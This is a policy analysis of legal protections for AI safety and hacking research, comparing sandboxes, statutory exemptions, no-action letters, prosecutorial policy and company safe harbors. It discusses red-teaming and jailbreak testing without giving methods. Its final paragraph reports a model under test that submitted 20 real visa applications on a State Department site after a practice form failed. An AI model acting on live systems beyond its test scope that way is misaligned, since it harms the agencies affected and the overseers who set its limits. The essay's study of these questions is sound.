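Some American programmes can relax more rules than the EU's can, but only rules within the jurisdiction of the authority that runs them. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026) describes how Utah's Office of AI Policy lets companies test new technology under customised oversight while the office studies where the state needs more regulation. The office and the relevant state agencies negotiate an agreement with each participant. Under the state's 2024 law, an agreement can reduce fines, allow time to fix a violation before any penalty, specify when the company must compensate users, and include other terms to fit the technology. All state requirements still apply unless the agreement expressly changes them.

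The 2024 law set a term of up to twelve months, which could be extended once by the same length. Participants must report incidents such as consumer harm or a privacy breach, and the office may remove them over such incidents.

ElizaChat, an early participant in Utah's programme, was developing a mental-health chatbot for teenagers and wanted to know how far a chatbot could go before the state treated it as practising therapy without a licence. In January 2026 Utah announced a test with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI handled that class alone. In both cases a state licensing rule written for human professionals stood in the way of a product, which is the kind of problem Utah's programme handles well.

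To qualify under the 2024 law, the university team would have to show that its technology offers consumers substantial benefits that may outweigh the risks. It could argue that consumers benefit when researchers find out what a model can attack, but this stretches a test written for products. Utah also cannot waive the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It could only offer relief from state rules, which probably do not hinder the team's work.

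Texas has a similar programme with longer terms. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, the state's Department of Information Resources can approve tests of an AI system for up to 36 months and extend them for good cause. Any agency that regulates the activity must also approve the test. During the test, participants can work without a state licence or registration they would otherwise need, and neither the attorney general nor state agencies may punish them for breaking a rule the programme has waived. The programme cannot waive the Act's core prohibitions, which include bans on intentionally developing AI to encourage crime or self-harm, or to produce child abuse imagery.

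Texas asks applicants to describe the system and its intended use, assess its effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and explain how they will limit any harm. Once admitted, they report every quarter. The department can remove them if the system poses an undue risk to the public or breaks a law that the state has not waived. Nothing in those requirements plainly excludes a university, so the team has a better chance of admission here than in Utah. But applicants must show that they comply with federal AI law, and the relief mostly concerns state licences, which nobody needs in order to run a hacking test on their own servers.

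### The British and federal proposals

In October 2025 the British government proposed an AI Growth Lab, a cross-sector sandbox in which the authorities could temporarily suspend or adjust particular regulations. It suggested starting with sectors such as health care, transport and professional services. Ministers asked whether central government or individual regulators should run it, and expected to need new legislation to change the rules. They ruled out altering protections for safety, consumers, workers, fundamental rights and intellectual property. A participant who broke the terms or created an unacceptable risk would have to stop and might be fined. Regulations that proved unnecessary in the tests could then be changed permanently.

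The proposal responded to firms that want to deploy AI but find old rules in the way. Security researchers have a similar complaint about the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which predates widespread internet use, but the government is addressing that problem separately, through the narrow research defence. Combining the two would make some sense, because a Growth Lab licence for supervised hacking tests could name the people and systems involved, which might ease officials' worry that a broad defence would protect criminals.

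Individual regulators in Britain also run smaller sandboxes. The medicines regulator's AI Airlock, for example, takes AI medical devices. Its pilot group included a Philips project that used AI to draft the conclusions of radiology reports, and a service from the company Newton's Tree that monitors AI tools once hospitals are using them. The monitoring service is a kind of safety work, but it was also a product, so the company had an ordinary commercial reason to take part.

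The American SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would go furthest. People who develop or deploy AI could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations that impede their work. The agency responsible for a regulation would have 90 days to respond, and the White House office could overrule a refusal. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. Applicants would have to explain how they would manage risks to health, safety and consumers, and report harmful incidents within 72 hours.

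This is the only federal programme of the group, and the CFAA and export controls are both federal law. However, the bill targets regulations that agencies write and enforce, and the CFAA is a criminal statute. Export controls fit better in principle, since the Commerce Department administers them by regulation. A team might ask for relief so that a foreign doctoral student could read its transcripts, but a White House office would presumably hesitate to waive controls that protect national security.

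The table compares the programmes from the university team's point of view. The last two columns are judgements, because no authority has ruled on such an application.

| Programme | Who decides | What it can relax | Longest term | Could the team enter alone? | Would relief cover hacking law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU national sandboxes | The national authority | AI Act fines and some limits on reusing personal data | Set in each plan | Only with a tool it means to release | No |
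| EU-level sandbox (not yet set up) | The AI Office | The same | Set in each plan | Unlikely | No |
| Utah | The Office of AI Policy and relevant agencies | State penalties and requirements | Two years under the 2024 law | Unlikely | Not federal law |
| Texas | The Department of Information Resources and relevant agencies | State licensing and similar rules | 36 months, extendable | Possibly | Not federal law |
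| UK AI Growth Lab (as proposed) | Ministers or regulators | Selected regulations | Not fixed | Unlikely | Not as proposed |
| SANDBOX Act (as proposed) | The White House science office, after consulting agencies | Federal regulations | Ten years | Possibly | Probably not |

### What regulators and companies gain

Sandboxes have advantages, even if they suit the university team badly. A company with a novel product can get an answer from the official who would otherwise enforce the rules against it, and the official sees the technology before writing guidance about it. Spain's guidelines, for example, give companies outside the sandbox some of the benefit of the work done inside it.

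The argument that regulators would learn from a sandbox may be stronger for hacking evaluations than for recruitment software. Regulators have few opportunities to watch a frontier model attempt an attack under controlled conditions, and the EU rules direct authorities to favour projects they can learn from. National authorities must also publish annual reports, or summaries of them, covering incidents and lessons learnt. But CybeRights (2026), a policy note written for the authorities that will run the sandboxes, argues that the sandboxes will fulfil their promise only if officials deliberately design them as "learning infrastructures".

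Ahern finds little empirical research on the effects of sandboxes, and most of it concerns financial technology, where researchers have linked them to higher venture investment. Investment would be a poor measure of success for safety research. A better measure would be whether the supervised tests found dangers that nobody would otherwise have found, but no programme has reported results of that kind.

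### Capacity, attractiveness and deregulation

Ahern's first worry is capacity. A sandbox takes a lot of staff time and directly helps only the companies it admits, whereas an advice service could answer simpler questions for many more. Marcelin notes that 16 of the 27 member states had not yet communicated any plans when she surveyed them in 2025. The extra year should help countries set up offices and write application forms. It is less likely to help them hire officials who can tell whether an isolated test environment would contain a capable hacking model, because regulators compete with AI companies for such people. The new rules encourage countries to share sandboxes and use outside laboratories, which is probably the only way most of them could supervise such a test.

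Sandboxes are also voluntary, so companies need a reason to join, and Ahern points out that they can't count on an easier route to approval. Unlike following official technical standards, completing a sandbox does not earn a company a presumption that its product complies with the Act. The exit report may still speed up the later assessment, and small firms get the advice free. This objection hardly matters for a research team, which has no product to approve.

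Her concern about confidentiality matters much more. The team's records would contain working attack methods and details of weaknesses in someone else's model. Article 57 allows publication of an exit report only if both the participant and the authority agree, and EU officials who read it are bound by confidentiality rules. The 2025 draft was less reassuring because it let the authority publish key findings and presumed that information was open to disclosure unless the plan marked it as confidential. A company can usually identify its trade secrets at the start, but a hacking study produces its most sensitive material partway through, so the team would need to mark whole categories of results as confidential before knowing what they were.

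Countries may also interpret the Act differently, and companies could then choose the most lenient sandbox. The common rules that the Commission adopted in November are partly meant to prevent this. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) complains more broadly that the Act has become a space for perpetual experiment, which makes its rules less stable. The repeated changes to the sandbox provisions support that view. A university that had planned to apply in August 2026 now faces a wait of up to a year in most countries.

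The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the opposite criticism of the SANDBOX Act, that it is deregulation. The bill's terms partly support this view. A waiver can last ten years, which is long for an experiment, and the White House could grant it over the objections of the agency that knows the risks. Supporters can reply that the waivers expire unless renewed, and that companies must disclose risks and report incidents, which they might not do if Congress repealed the rules.

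The criticism is much weaker against the EU's sandboxes, which leave almost every duty in place. It also has limited force against a sandbox for hacking evaluations, if the team's purpose is to find dangers and nobody sells the system to the public in the meantime. A government could admit such teams without loosening any rule on commercial AI products, but it would have to drop the product requirement and involve the authorities that enforce hacking law. So far, none of these programmes does both.

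## What do research exemptions written into law protect?

If the law itself exempted the university team's research, the team could start work without applying for an official's approval, and new leadership at a regulator could not end the project with a letter. But exemptions differ in how much they leave to officials. Researchers decide for themselves, at least at first, whether they fall within the EU AI Act's exclusions, whereas Britain's new defence for people who test image models will protect only those whom a minister has authorised.

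### The AI Act's exclusions for research

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research in two ways. Article 2(6), as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems and models specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...", along with their output. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. A model built only for research can therefore stay outside the Act permanently, but work on a commercial model is excluded only until launch.

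The "sole purpose" condition in Article 2(6) is demanding. Safety researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive people so that they can study how to detect deception. That model easily meets the condition because nobody would use it for anything else. A commercial chatbot does not, even if a university uses it only for experiments, because its developer built it to sell. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 25 No application to scientific research and development*, part of the Act's preamble, confirms that the Act still applies to any other AI system used for research.

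The university team's research therefore doesn't exempt a commercial frontier model from the Act. This has little effect on the team, since the Act's duties for such models fall mainly on the company that supplies them. But to measure the model's hacking ability, the team would probably connect it to tools that let it scan networks and run code, and the combination could count as a new AI system. Article 2(6) would exclude that system from the Act as long as research was its only purpose. If the team presented the system as a future product to enter an EU sandbox, the system would lose that exclusion, although Article 2(8) would still exclude development and laboratory tests before release.

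The question is harder for developers, because they often use new models themselves before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. The Act doesn't say outright whether it covers this internal use, but Pistillo argues from its definitions that it does. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, including "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its European staff a new model may therefore have put it into service, even if no customer ever sees it.

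On that reading, Article 2(8) protects the developer's safety testers only until their colleagues start using the model. After that the company would need Article 2(6), which Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, describes as a selective exception, not a general one for internal models. A model that also drafts contracts for the legal department has more than one purpose. A model that only helps to design its successors is harder to classify. Its developer could call that scientific research, but a regulator could answer that it is product development, or that the company trained the model for general use and only later assigned it to research. Pistillo treats the Act's application to internal deployment as an open question.

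If "scientific research" includes building the next commercial model, companies could keep some of their most powerful systems outside the EU AI Act by using them only for that work. But if the term is read very strictly, the Act could apply to a university whose research has an industrial partner. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article in the health-care trade press, reports both concerns and calls for clearer definitions and more openness about research with private partners.

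The exclusion in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. An attack on dummy servers in an isolated test environment is clearly a laboratory test. If the researchers connected the model to the internet to see whether it could find vulnerable machines, they would probably lose the exclusion and risk breaking hacking law. It is less clear whether the exclusion would cover a study in which volunteers used an unreleased chatbot at home for a month to see whether it made them better at writing malicious code, because the study would be controlled but wouldn't take place in a laboratory.

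No authority certifies in advance that a project qualifies for the exemption. The team judges for itself, and if a regulator later disagrees, a court would have to decide. Even if the team won, it would be exempt only from the AI Act. According to the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), researchers should still follow recognised ethical and professional standards and the rest of EU law.

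### Copyright exemptions that last three years

Section 1201 of American copyright law, which bans bypassing technical locks, has its own procedure for making exceptions. Every three years, anyone may petition the Copyright Office for a new one. The office publishes the proposals, takes written evidence from supporters and opponents, and holds hearings. Its head, the Register of Copyrights, consults the Commerce Department and writes a recommendation. The Librarian of Congress then issues the final rule.

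Petitioners have to show that the prohibition is hindering lawful uses of copyrighted works, or probably will within the next three years. Under the statute, the Librarian must consider, among other things, the effect on research and teaching and on the market for the works, and may also consider "such other factors as the Librarian considers appropriate". Officials therefore have plenty of discretion over whether to grant an exemption. Anybody who meets its terms can then rely on it without asking, so officials have very little discretion over who uses it.

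An exemption expires after three years unless the Librarian of Congress renews it. The Copyright Office has a shorter procedure for renewals that nobody seriously opposes, so a well-established exemption is fairly safe. But the exemption covers only the act of bypassing a digital lock. It does not permit researchers to distribute the tools they used, and it is not a defence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

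In the 2024 round, AI researchers asked for an exemption for their work on trustworthiness. The existing exemption for security research did not clearly cover tests for problems such as toxic or inaccurate answers and fake intimate images. Academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, supported the petition. The Justice Department and members of Congress also wrote to the office in favour of protecting AI research, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

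The Librarian acknowledged the value of the research but refused the exemption, partly because the office thought the main techniques were already lawful under section 1201. The Hacking Policy Council had asked for that clarification, so the explanation was still useful to the campaigners.

The clarification is weaker than an exemption because a court must apply an exemption but could read section 1201 differently from the Copyright Office. Unlike an exemption, though, the office's reading has no expiry date. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's account is largely celebratory, but it says only that researchers who use these techniques alone "may not be liable" and may have grounds to dismiss a legal threat as bogus.

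The 2024 exemptions run until October 2027, when the next round is due to finish. For the 2024 round, the office took petitions for new exemptions in the summer of 2023. If it kept to the same timetable, petitions for the 2027 round were due in the summer of 2026, and a team with a new problem would have to wait for the 2030 round. Three years is a very long time in AI, so petitioners have to predict what locks researchers will face on models that don't exist yet.

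### Britain's authorised testers

Britain's scheme for testing image models addresses the fact that the ban on child sexual abuse material applies even to safety testers. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that testers faced "significant legal jeopardy" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's collection on the Act. Section 111 lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. The testers must be investigating whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or testing whether people could use it to do so.

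The offences include making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, creating fake intimate images of adults, and possessing manuals on child abuse. An earlier version of the bill covered only child abuse material. Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that ministers widened the bill to protect adults too, particularly women, and to allow tests of whether a model gives advice on grooming.

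Ministers will choose the testers, and the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images online. A university could be authorised under section 111 but is not entitled to be. The regulations may attach conditions, charge fees to recover the government's costs, and allow ministers to vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. They may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

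The government promised to set up a group of experts to help design the safeguards, which are meant to protect sensitive data, stop illegal images from leaking and look after the researchers who have to see those images. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, helped shape the law, according to its *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

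The Act leaves the authorisation of testers to regulations instead of exempting all good-faith testing. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) argues that the right testers and precautions will change as the technology does, and that delays in authorising new testers could leave dangerous models untested. Parliament must therefore approve the regulations but does not vote on individual authorisations, which the memorandum calls "essentially a contractual or regulatory process".

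That is a reasonable way to control access to such harmful material, since an open exemption would let offenders claim to be researchers. But the scheme shares a weakness with discretionary relief, because section 111 does not require ministers to give reasons for withdrawing an authorisation and does not mention appeals. Section 110, on age and consent checks for online pornography, expressly lets ministers provide for appeals against a regulator's decisions. The testing regulations could add similar protections. Without them, a tester who lost authorisation would have to ask a court for judicial review.

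The scheme would still be much better for a tester than an assurance from the police, because a defendant can plead a statutory defence in court whatever the prosecutor thinks of the research.

Nobody can rely on the defence until ministers make regulations. Section 111, which came into force on 29 June 2026, only gives them the power to create it. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, published in May, described this as a delegated power, and no regulations appear to have followed by early December. Until regulations are in place and a minister has authorised the tester, someone who generates an illegal image during a safety test is in much the same legal position as before.

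A similar defence for the university team's hacking study would almost certainly need its own legislation. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulation, with Parliament's approval, but the defence covers tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material, and breaking into a computer doesn't create such material. The government also justified this power as a way to keep up with changes to the law on prohibited images.

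The United States has no equivalent federal scheme. The nearest provision is a defence for people who possess fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. It might help a tester who gets one such image by accident, but it covers only possession, not production, so it would not help someone who deliberately runs thousands of prompts to measure how often a model fails.

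### Frontier AI laws in the American states

Legislators wrote the new state laws on frontier AI mainly to regulate developers, not to protect safety researchers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the act, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

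These laws rarely apply to universities. New York's RAISE Act imposes duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California imposes its heaviest duties above the same threshold. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also exempted accredited universities from being treated as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. Such an exemption would help a university that trained its own frontier model, but not one that tested a company's model, because the tester would have no duties under the Act anyway.

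SB 53 protects some safety researchers by barring developers from retaliating against employees who are responsible for assessing critical risks and report a serious danger to the authorities. An independent researcher who finds the same danger can lose access to the model, and the Act offers no remedy. This is an odd gap in a law designed to produce evidence about AI risks. Singer and colleagues say that California will need a stronger system for evaluating models.

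The ten state measures reviewed in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* lack a safe harbor for security researchers, but they don't create new offences or liabilities for them either, so researchers' legal position is no worse than before.

The danger is indirect, because developers who must plan for cyberattacks may also block legitimate testers. The bills themselves deal with catastrophes. California and the states that followed its wording set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no authorised test comes close. Disclose.io accepts this reading of the law but doubts that companies will act on it. A developer can't tell from a prompt how much damage will follow, so its filters have to respond to any capability that could in theory cause a catastrophe.

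This argument is plausible, but Disclose.io labels it an inference, and AI companies were already refusing hacking requests before anyone drafted the bills. Testing it would require comparing how often developers refused authorised security work before and after the laws took effect. The review also concentrates on people who use a model to examine another system, as the university team does when its model attacks the university's servers. New filters against hacking requests would barely affect an auditor who looks for discrimination in a model's own answers.

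The definitions differ in ways that affect the team. California and several other states cover a cyberattack that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This excludes attacks that a human tester directs step by step. It doesn't clearly exclude attacks by an AI agent that probes the university's servers overnight, even though the university has authorised them all. Only the damage threshold separates that test from the risk that developers must plan for.

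Connecticut's law avoids the problem by defining a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner granted. An authorised test is therefore not a cyberattack, however little supervision the agent has. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other states but notes that it falls short of a safe harbor. The law doesn't require developers to plan for authorised tests as a risk, but they can still treat those tests as misuse and block the tester's account.

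A state could go further and stop developers from enforcing their terms of service against good-faith testers who take specified precautions. Contracts are largely a matter of state law, so a state would have more power to do this than to protect testers from federal hacking law, which it can't change. But the legislature would have to define good faith, and any definition loose enough to include unfamiliar research would also attract people who want an excuse for misuse.

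### A defence in court or permission in advance

The table compares these provisions from the university team's point of view. The last column is a judgement.

| Provision | Who decides that a researcher qualifies? | When does it end? | Would it help the hacking study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2(6) | The researcher, then a regulator or court if challenged | When research stops being the sole purpose, or legislators amend the Act | For the team's own test software |
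| AI Act, Article 2(8) | The same | When the system goes on the market or into service, or real-world testing starts | For software the team has not yet released or put into use |
| Section 1201 exemption | The researcher, under terms set by the Librarian of Congress | After three years, unless renewed | Only where the team must break a technical lock |
| British testing defence | A minister | When the minister withdraws it, or as the regulations provide | No |
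| State frontier AI laws | Nobody, as they contain no safe harbor for independent researchers | Not applicable | No |

The main advantage of an exemption written into law is that a researcher can plead it in court against a hostile official. But a court usually considers a defence only after somebody has brought a case, and by then the researcher may have lost a year's work and a lot of money. A university that wants to avoid becoming a test case may prefer a regulator's letter to a defence its lawyers think would probably succeed, even though the letter binds far fewer people.

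The British testing scheme could give a tester both a minister's written permission before starting and a defence to rely on afterwards. But the tester would depend on officials, and independence from them is what makes a legal exemption attractive. The AI Act's exclusions preserve that independence but leave the team uncertain about what phrases such as "sole purpose" cover.

Laws also take a long time to write and can go out of date quickly. Britain's government announced its testing scheme in November 2025 and had the power to create the defence seven months later, which is fast for legislation, but developers released several generations of models while testers waited. The AI Act's exclusions have a different timing problem. Article 2(8) assumes that testing comes before use, which is true of a lift or a medical device. But AI companies use a model internally while they are still testing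 it, then keep changing it after release, so researchers can't always tell whether the exclusion covers a particular test.

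## What is a promise not to enforce worth to a researcher?

Promising not to enforce a law takes officials much less time than writing an exemption takes a legislature, and officials can tailor the promise to one team's experiment. The promise's value to the university team depends on its wording and on who else could still take action against the team.

### A no-action letter, clause by clause

Under the CFTC's rule, the staff of one division state that they "will not recommend enforcement action to the Commission" if a named party carries out a described plan. The promise covers only what that division's staff will recommend, and only for that party and that plan.

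The letter does not bind the commissioners, who could bring a case without a recommendation or on the advice of another division, though that would be unusual. The promise also covers only a "specific provision" of the law, which the applicant must cite by number. If the team's plan might breach two provisions and its lawyers notice only one, the letter does not cover the other.

Only the people a letter addresses can rely on it, according to FindLaw's *CFTC Clarifies Applicability of “Letters” Definitions*, but an applicant can name others who should benefit. The university could therefore include a partner laboratory from the start. A laboratory that joined in the second year would need its own letter.

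The rule is a little more flexible about the plan itself. Staff won't answer hypothetical questions, but an applicant may describe several alternative versions of a plan and ask for relief for each. A team could cover three existing models in one request, but not an unreleased one, because it must set out the material facts of every version.

Applying carries some risk too. An applicant who withdraws a request has to tell the staff whether it will go ahead anyway, so a team that lost patience would have to either abandon its study or tell the regulator that it was proceeding without relief. Confidential treatment requires a separate request, which a team describing attack methods would need to make. Staff will generally refuse the letter if they ask for more information and the team does not supply it within thirty days.

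The eCFR text leaves the decision to issue a letter "entirely within the discretion of Commission staff". It has no clause on withdrawing a letter, so it sets no notice period or grounds for doing so. The letters usually reserve the staff's power to modify, suspend or end the relief. Courts may impose limits, which the next section examines.

### Who could still take action?

Even a letter that staff never withdraw does not bind private companies, other federal agencies or state prosecutors, who can use state computer-crime laws.

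Authorities sometimes ignore each other's permissions. In September 2019 Iowa's court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its buildings, and two of the firm's employees entered a county courthouse at night. The county sheriff arrested them even though they carried a letter of authorisation. Prosecutors charged them with burglary, then reduced the charges and dropped them months later. The two men had permission from the state's own courts, which is better protection against a state prosecutor than anything a federal regulator could offer the university team.

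A later administration poses a different kind of risk because it can revisit past work. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges. If officials approved a study in 2027, successors who disliked it could withdraw the promise in 2029 and examine the work the team had already done.

The team would have some defence against that, which lawyers call entrapment by estoppel. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), a state commission told witnesses that they had a right not to answer its questions, and Ohio then convicted them for not answering. The Supreme Court overturned most of the convictions because a state may not punish people for doing what its own officials had told them they could do. But a no-action letter doesn't fully fit this defence. Staff who say they won't recommend enforcement have not said that the conduct is lawful. Courts also usually expect the assurance to come from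 an official with authority over the law in question, so a letter from a financial regulator would be weak evidence in a hacking trial.

### Upstart and the model that changed

The closest precedent for AI comes from consumer lending. Upstart, an American online lending company, uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan and at what price. Its inputs have included applicants' education and employment as well as their credit history. Such a model can disadvantage a racial group even if nobody intended it to, so Upstart could not be sure how regulators would apply the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending.

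In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart. Staff wrote that they had no present intention of recommending action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In return, Upstart agreed to test its model and share information about the results.

The bureau published some of those results in August 2019. Upstart had compared its model with a hypothetical one that used conventional credit data and no machine learning. Its own model approved 27% more applicants, at interest rates 16% lower on average. The bureau reported no disparities by race, sex or age that called for further analysis.

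This was useful evidence, and regulators would probably not have obtained it without the letter. But it compared Upstart with an imaginary lender, so it could not show how applicants would have fared with Upstart's real competitors. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, ran a simpler test using hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method, but later that year it agreed to let an outside law firm monitor its lending. The letter protected Upstart from action by one regulator but did not prevent criticism from others.

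The bureau issued Upstart a second letter in November 2020, meant to last three years. Upstart then wanted to add a significant number of new variables to its model, which the bureau would have needed time to review. The company valued the freedom to update its model without waiting more than the letter's protection, so it asked to give up the letter. The bureau ended it in June 2022, almost a year and a half early.

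The university team would be in a worse position than Upstart, which decided when its own model changed. If a developer updates a frontier model every month and a regulator needs two months to review each amendment to a letter, the developer will have replaced each version twice by the time the regulator approves it.

The developer could help by keeping an old version available. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* lists continued access to an unchanging model as one of researchers' needs, because they can't reproduce an experiment on a system that keeps changing. A frozen version would also keep the letter accurate. But the team would then be measuring the hacking ability of a model most customers had stopped using.

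Another solution would be for the letter to describe the experiment in detail but allow a range of models. The bureau could not have done this for Upstart, because the legal doubt was about the model's decisions. In a hacking study, the doubt is mostly about which computers the model can reach, so a letter could specify the servers, the network and the staff, and allow any model below some level of ability. The regulator would still have to set that level, and a network that contains one model might not contain a more capable one.

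Since then, the bureau's policy has given applicants little to rely on. The bureau abandoned the policy behind the second letter in September 2022 and withdrew the January 2025 replacement within four months. It does not appear to have adopted another, so a company in Upstart's position would have no published terms to apply under.

### The Justice Department's promise to security researchers

For a researcher worried about prison, a promise from prosecutors is more useful than one from a financial regulator. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the evidence shows that a person was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. Unlike a no-action letter, this policy covers everyone who meets its terms, without an application.

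*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* quotes the department's definition of good-faith research. The person must access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety. A person who finds a flaw and threatens to publish it unless the owner pays is not acting in good faith, even if they call it research.

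Read strictly, "solely" could exclude academics, who usually also want a publication and sometimes a patent. Prosecutors are unlikely to read it that way, but the policy leaves the interpretation to them. The condition about avoiding harm would matter more to the university team. If its model escaped and entered a stranger's server, prosecutors would presumably ask how carefully the team had isolated the network, and a careless team would struggle to meet the definition.

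The definition also does not cover all AI safety work, so the *Safe Harbor* paper extends it to what it calls "safety research", which includes drawing out any behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids. The department has not adopted this extension. The table applies the 2022 definition to some common tests. Its answers are judgements, because no court has ruled on them.

| Test | Is it security research under the policy? | Would the tester need the policy? |
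|---|---|---|
| Tricking a chatbot into revealing other users' data | Yes, if the tester takes care and uses the result to fix the flaw | Yes |
| Jailbreaking a model to obtain attack code, through a valid account | Arguably, because a safeguard has failed | Probably not |
| Measuring racial bias in a model's answers | No | Probably not |
| Testing whether a model deceives its users | No | Probably not |
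| Letting a model attack the university's own servers | Yes, if the aim is to find or study flaws | No, because the owner has agreed |

This gap is not very serious, because tests for bias or deception mostly use a model as any customer would, which is probably not hacking after *Van Buren*. Under the same 2022 policy, prosecutors should not bring charges under the Act solely because someone broke a website's terms of service. A researcher studying bias would need more protection if the company had closed their account and told them to stay away, because returning could count as unauthorised access and the research would not count as security work.

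The policy creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If prosecutors ignore their own manual and charge a researcher, the researcher cannot ask a judge to dismiss the case on that ground. The policy also does not prevent an investigation, and agents might seize the team's computers and keep them for months before deciding that the research was in good faith. It applies only to the hacking statute, so a prosecutor could still consider wire fraud charges, and state prosecutors do not have to follow it.

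The department does not appear to have withdrawn the policy since 2022, but it could do so by editing the manual, without consulting anyone. For now, the policy protects researchers more than its legal status suggests, because federal prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime specialists before they charge anyone under the Act. A local office that misunderstood a piece of research would have to explain its case to people who know the field.

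### What AI companies promise

Most outside researchers are more likely to face action from a company than from a prosecutor. The *Safe Harbor* paper reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or any chance to appeal. It also reports that, in response, some researchers choose milder attacks than the ones they think matter most or share sensitive findings only with close contacts, and many wait to see what happens to whoever goes first. These observations come from informal discussions among the researchers who wrote the paper and their colleagues. They are believable, but they don't show how common any of this is.

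Companies already run access programmes for selected researchers, but the paper argues that these are no substitute for protection. Applicants with contacts inside a company seemed to do better, and others might never hear back. A company that chooses its own critics can also favour those who share its views.

The paper's legal safe harbor, a promise not to sue, would protect researchers who follow the company's rules for reporting flaws. It is easier to give than the technical safe harbor, a promise not to suspend accounts, because companies have little to gain from suing. The legal promise can also help a researcher against a prosecutor, because the company's consent makes the access authorised, whereas a regulator's letter does not change whether conduct is lawful.

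A promise not to ban accounts burdens the company more, because its automatic filters can't tell a researcher's prompts from those of a criminal who claims to be one. The paper suggests that companies let trusted universities or nonprofit organisations decide who gets a protected account. Otherwise, companies could give suspended researchers a clear way to appeal. The first option would suit the university team, which could apply through an institution that already knows its work. An appeal would be better for an independent researcher, who has no institution to apply through, though it comes only after the account has closed and the experiment has stopped.

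Both proposals cover models that the public can already use, so the team would still need a contract with the developer to test a model before release or with its safeguards switched off.

Developers' terms still restrict this work. Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in 2025, prohibits jailbreaking its models to produce harmful output without the company's prior authorisation. OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from bypassing its safety measures. Both companies also pay selected outsiders to do these things. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would defeat its biological safeguards across a whole set of questions. Only applicants who had been vetted and had signed a non-disclosure agreement could take part. An arrangement like that is of little use to someone who wants to publish an independent assessment.

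HackerOne, a company that runs programmes through which hackers report flaws to businesses, tried to standardise the promise in January 2026. Any organisation can adopt its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. An adopter treats good-faith AI research as authorised and agrees not to take legal action over it. The adopter also waives, within limits, any terms of service that would forbid the research, and agrees to support the researcher if somebody else brings a claim. HackerOne already had a similar text for ordinary security research, but AI tests often look for harmful or unexpected behaviour that nobody would call a security flaw. The Justice Department's definition leaves out the same kind of testing.

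A common text should save researchers from comparing every company's terms. However, it covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. A bank that adopts it can authorise tests of its customer-service chatbot, but not of the frontier model underneath, which belongs to someone else. Waiving the terms of service removes the official reason for closing a researcher's account, though an automatic filter may still close it. The framework helps the university team only if the developer of the model they want to test signs up, and that developer can later withdraw.

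### The White House and companies that report incidents

In autumn 2026 the American government began to consider leniency for a different group, companies whose AI systems had already caused trouble. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had failed to load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, and the department processed none of them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

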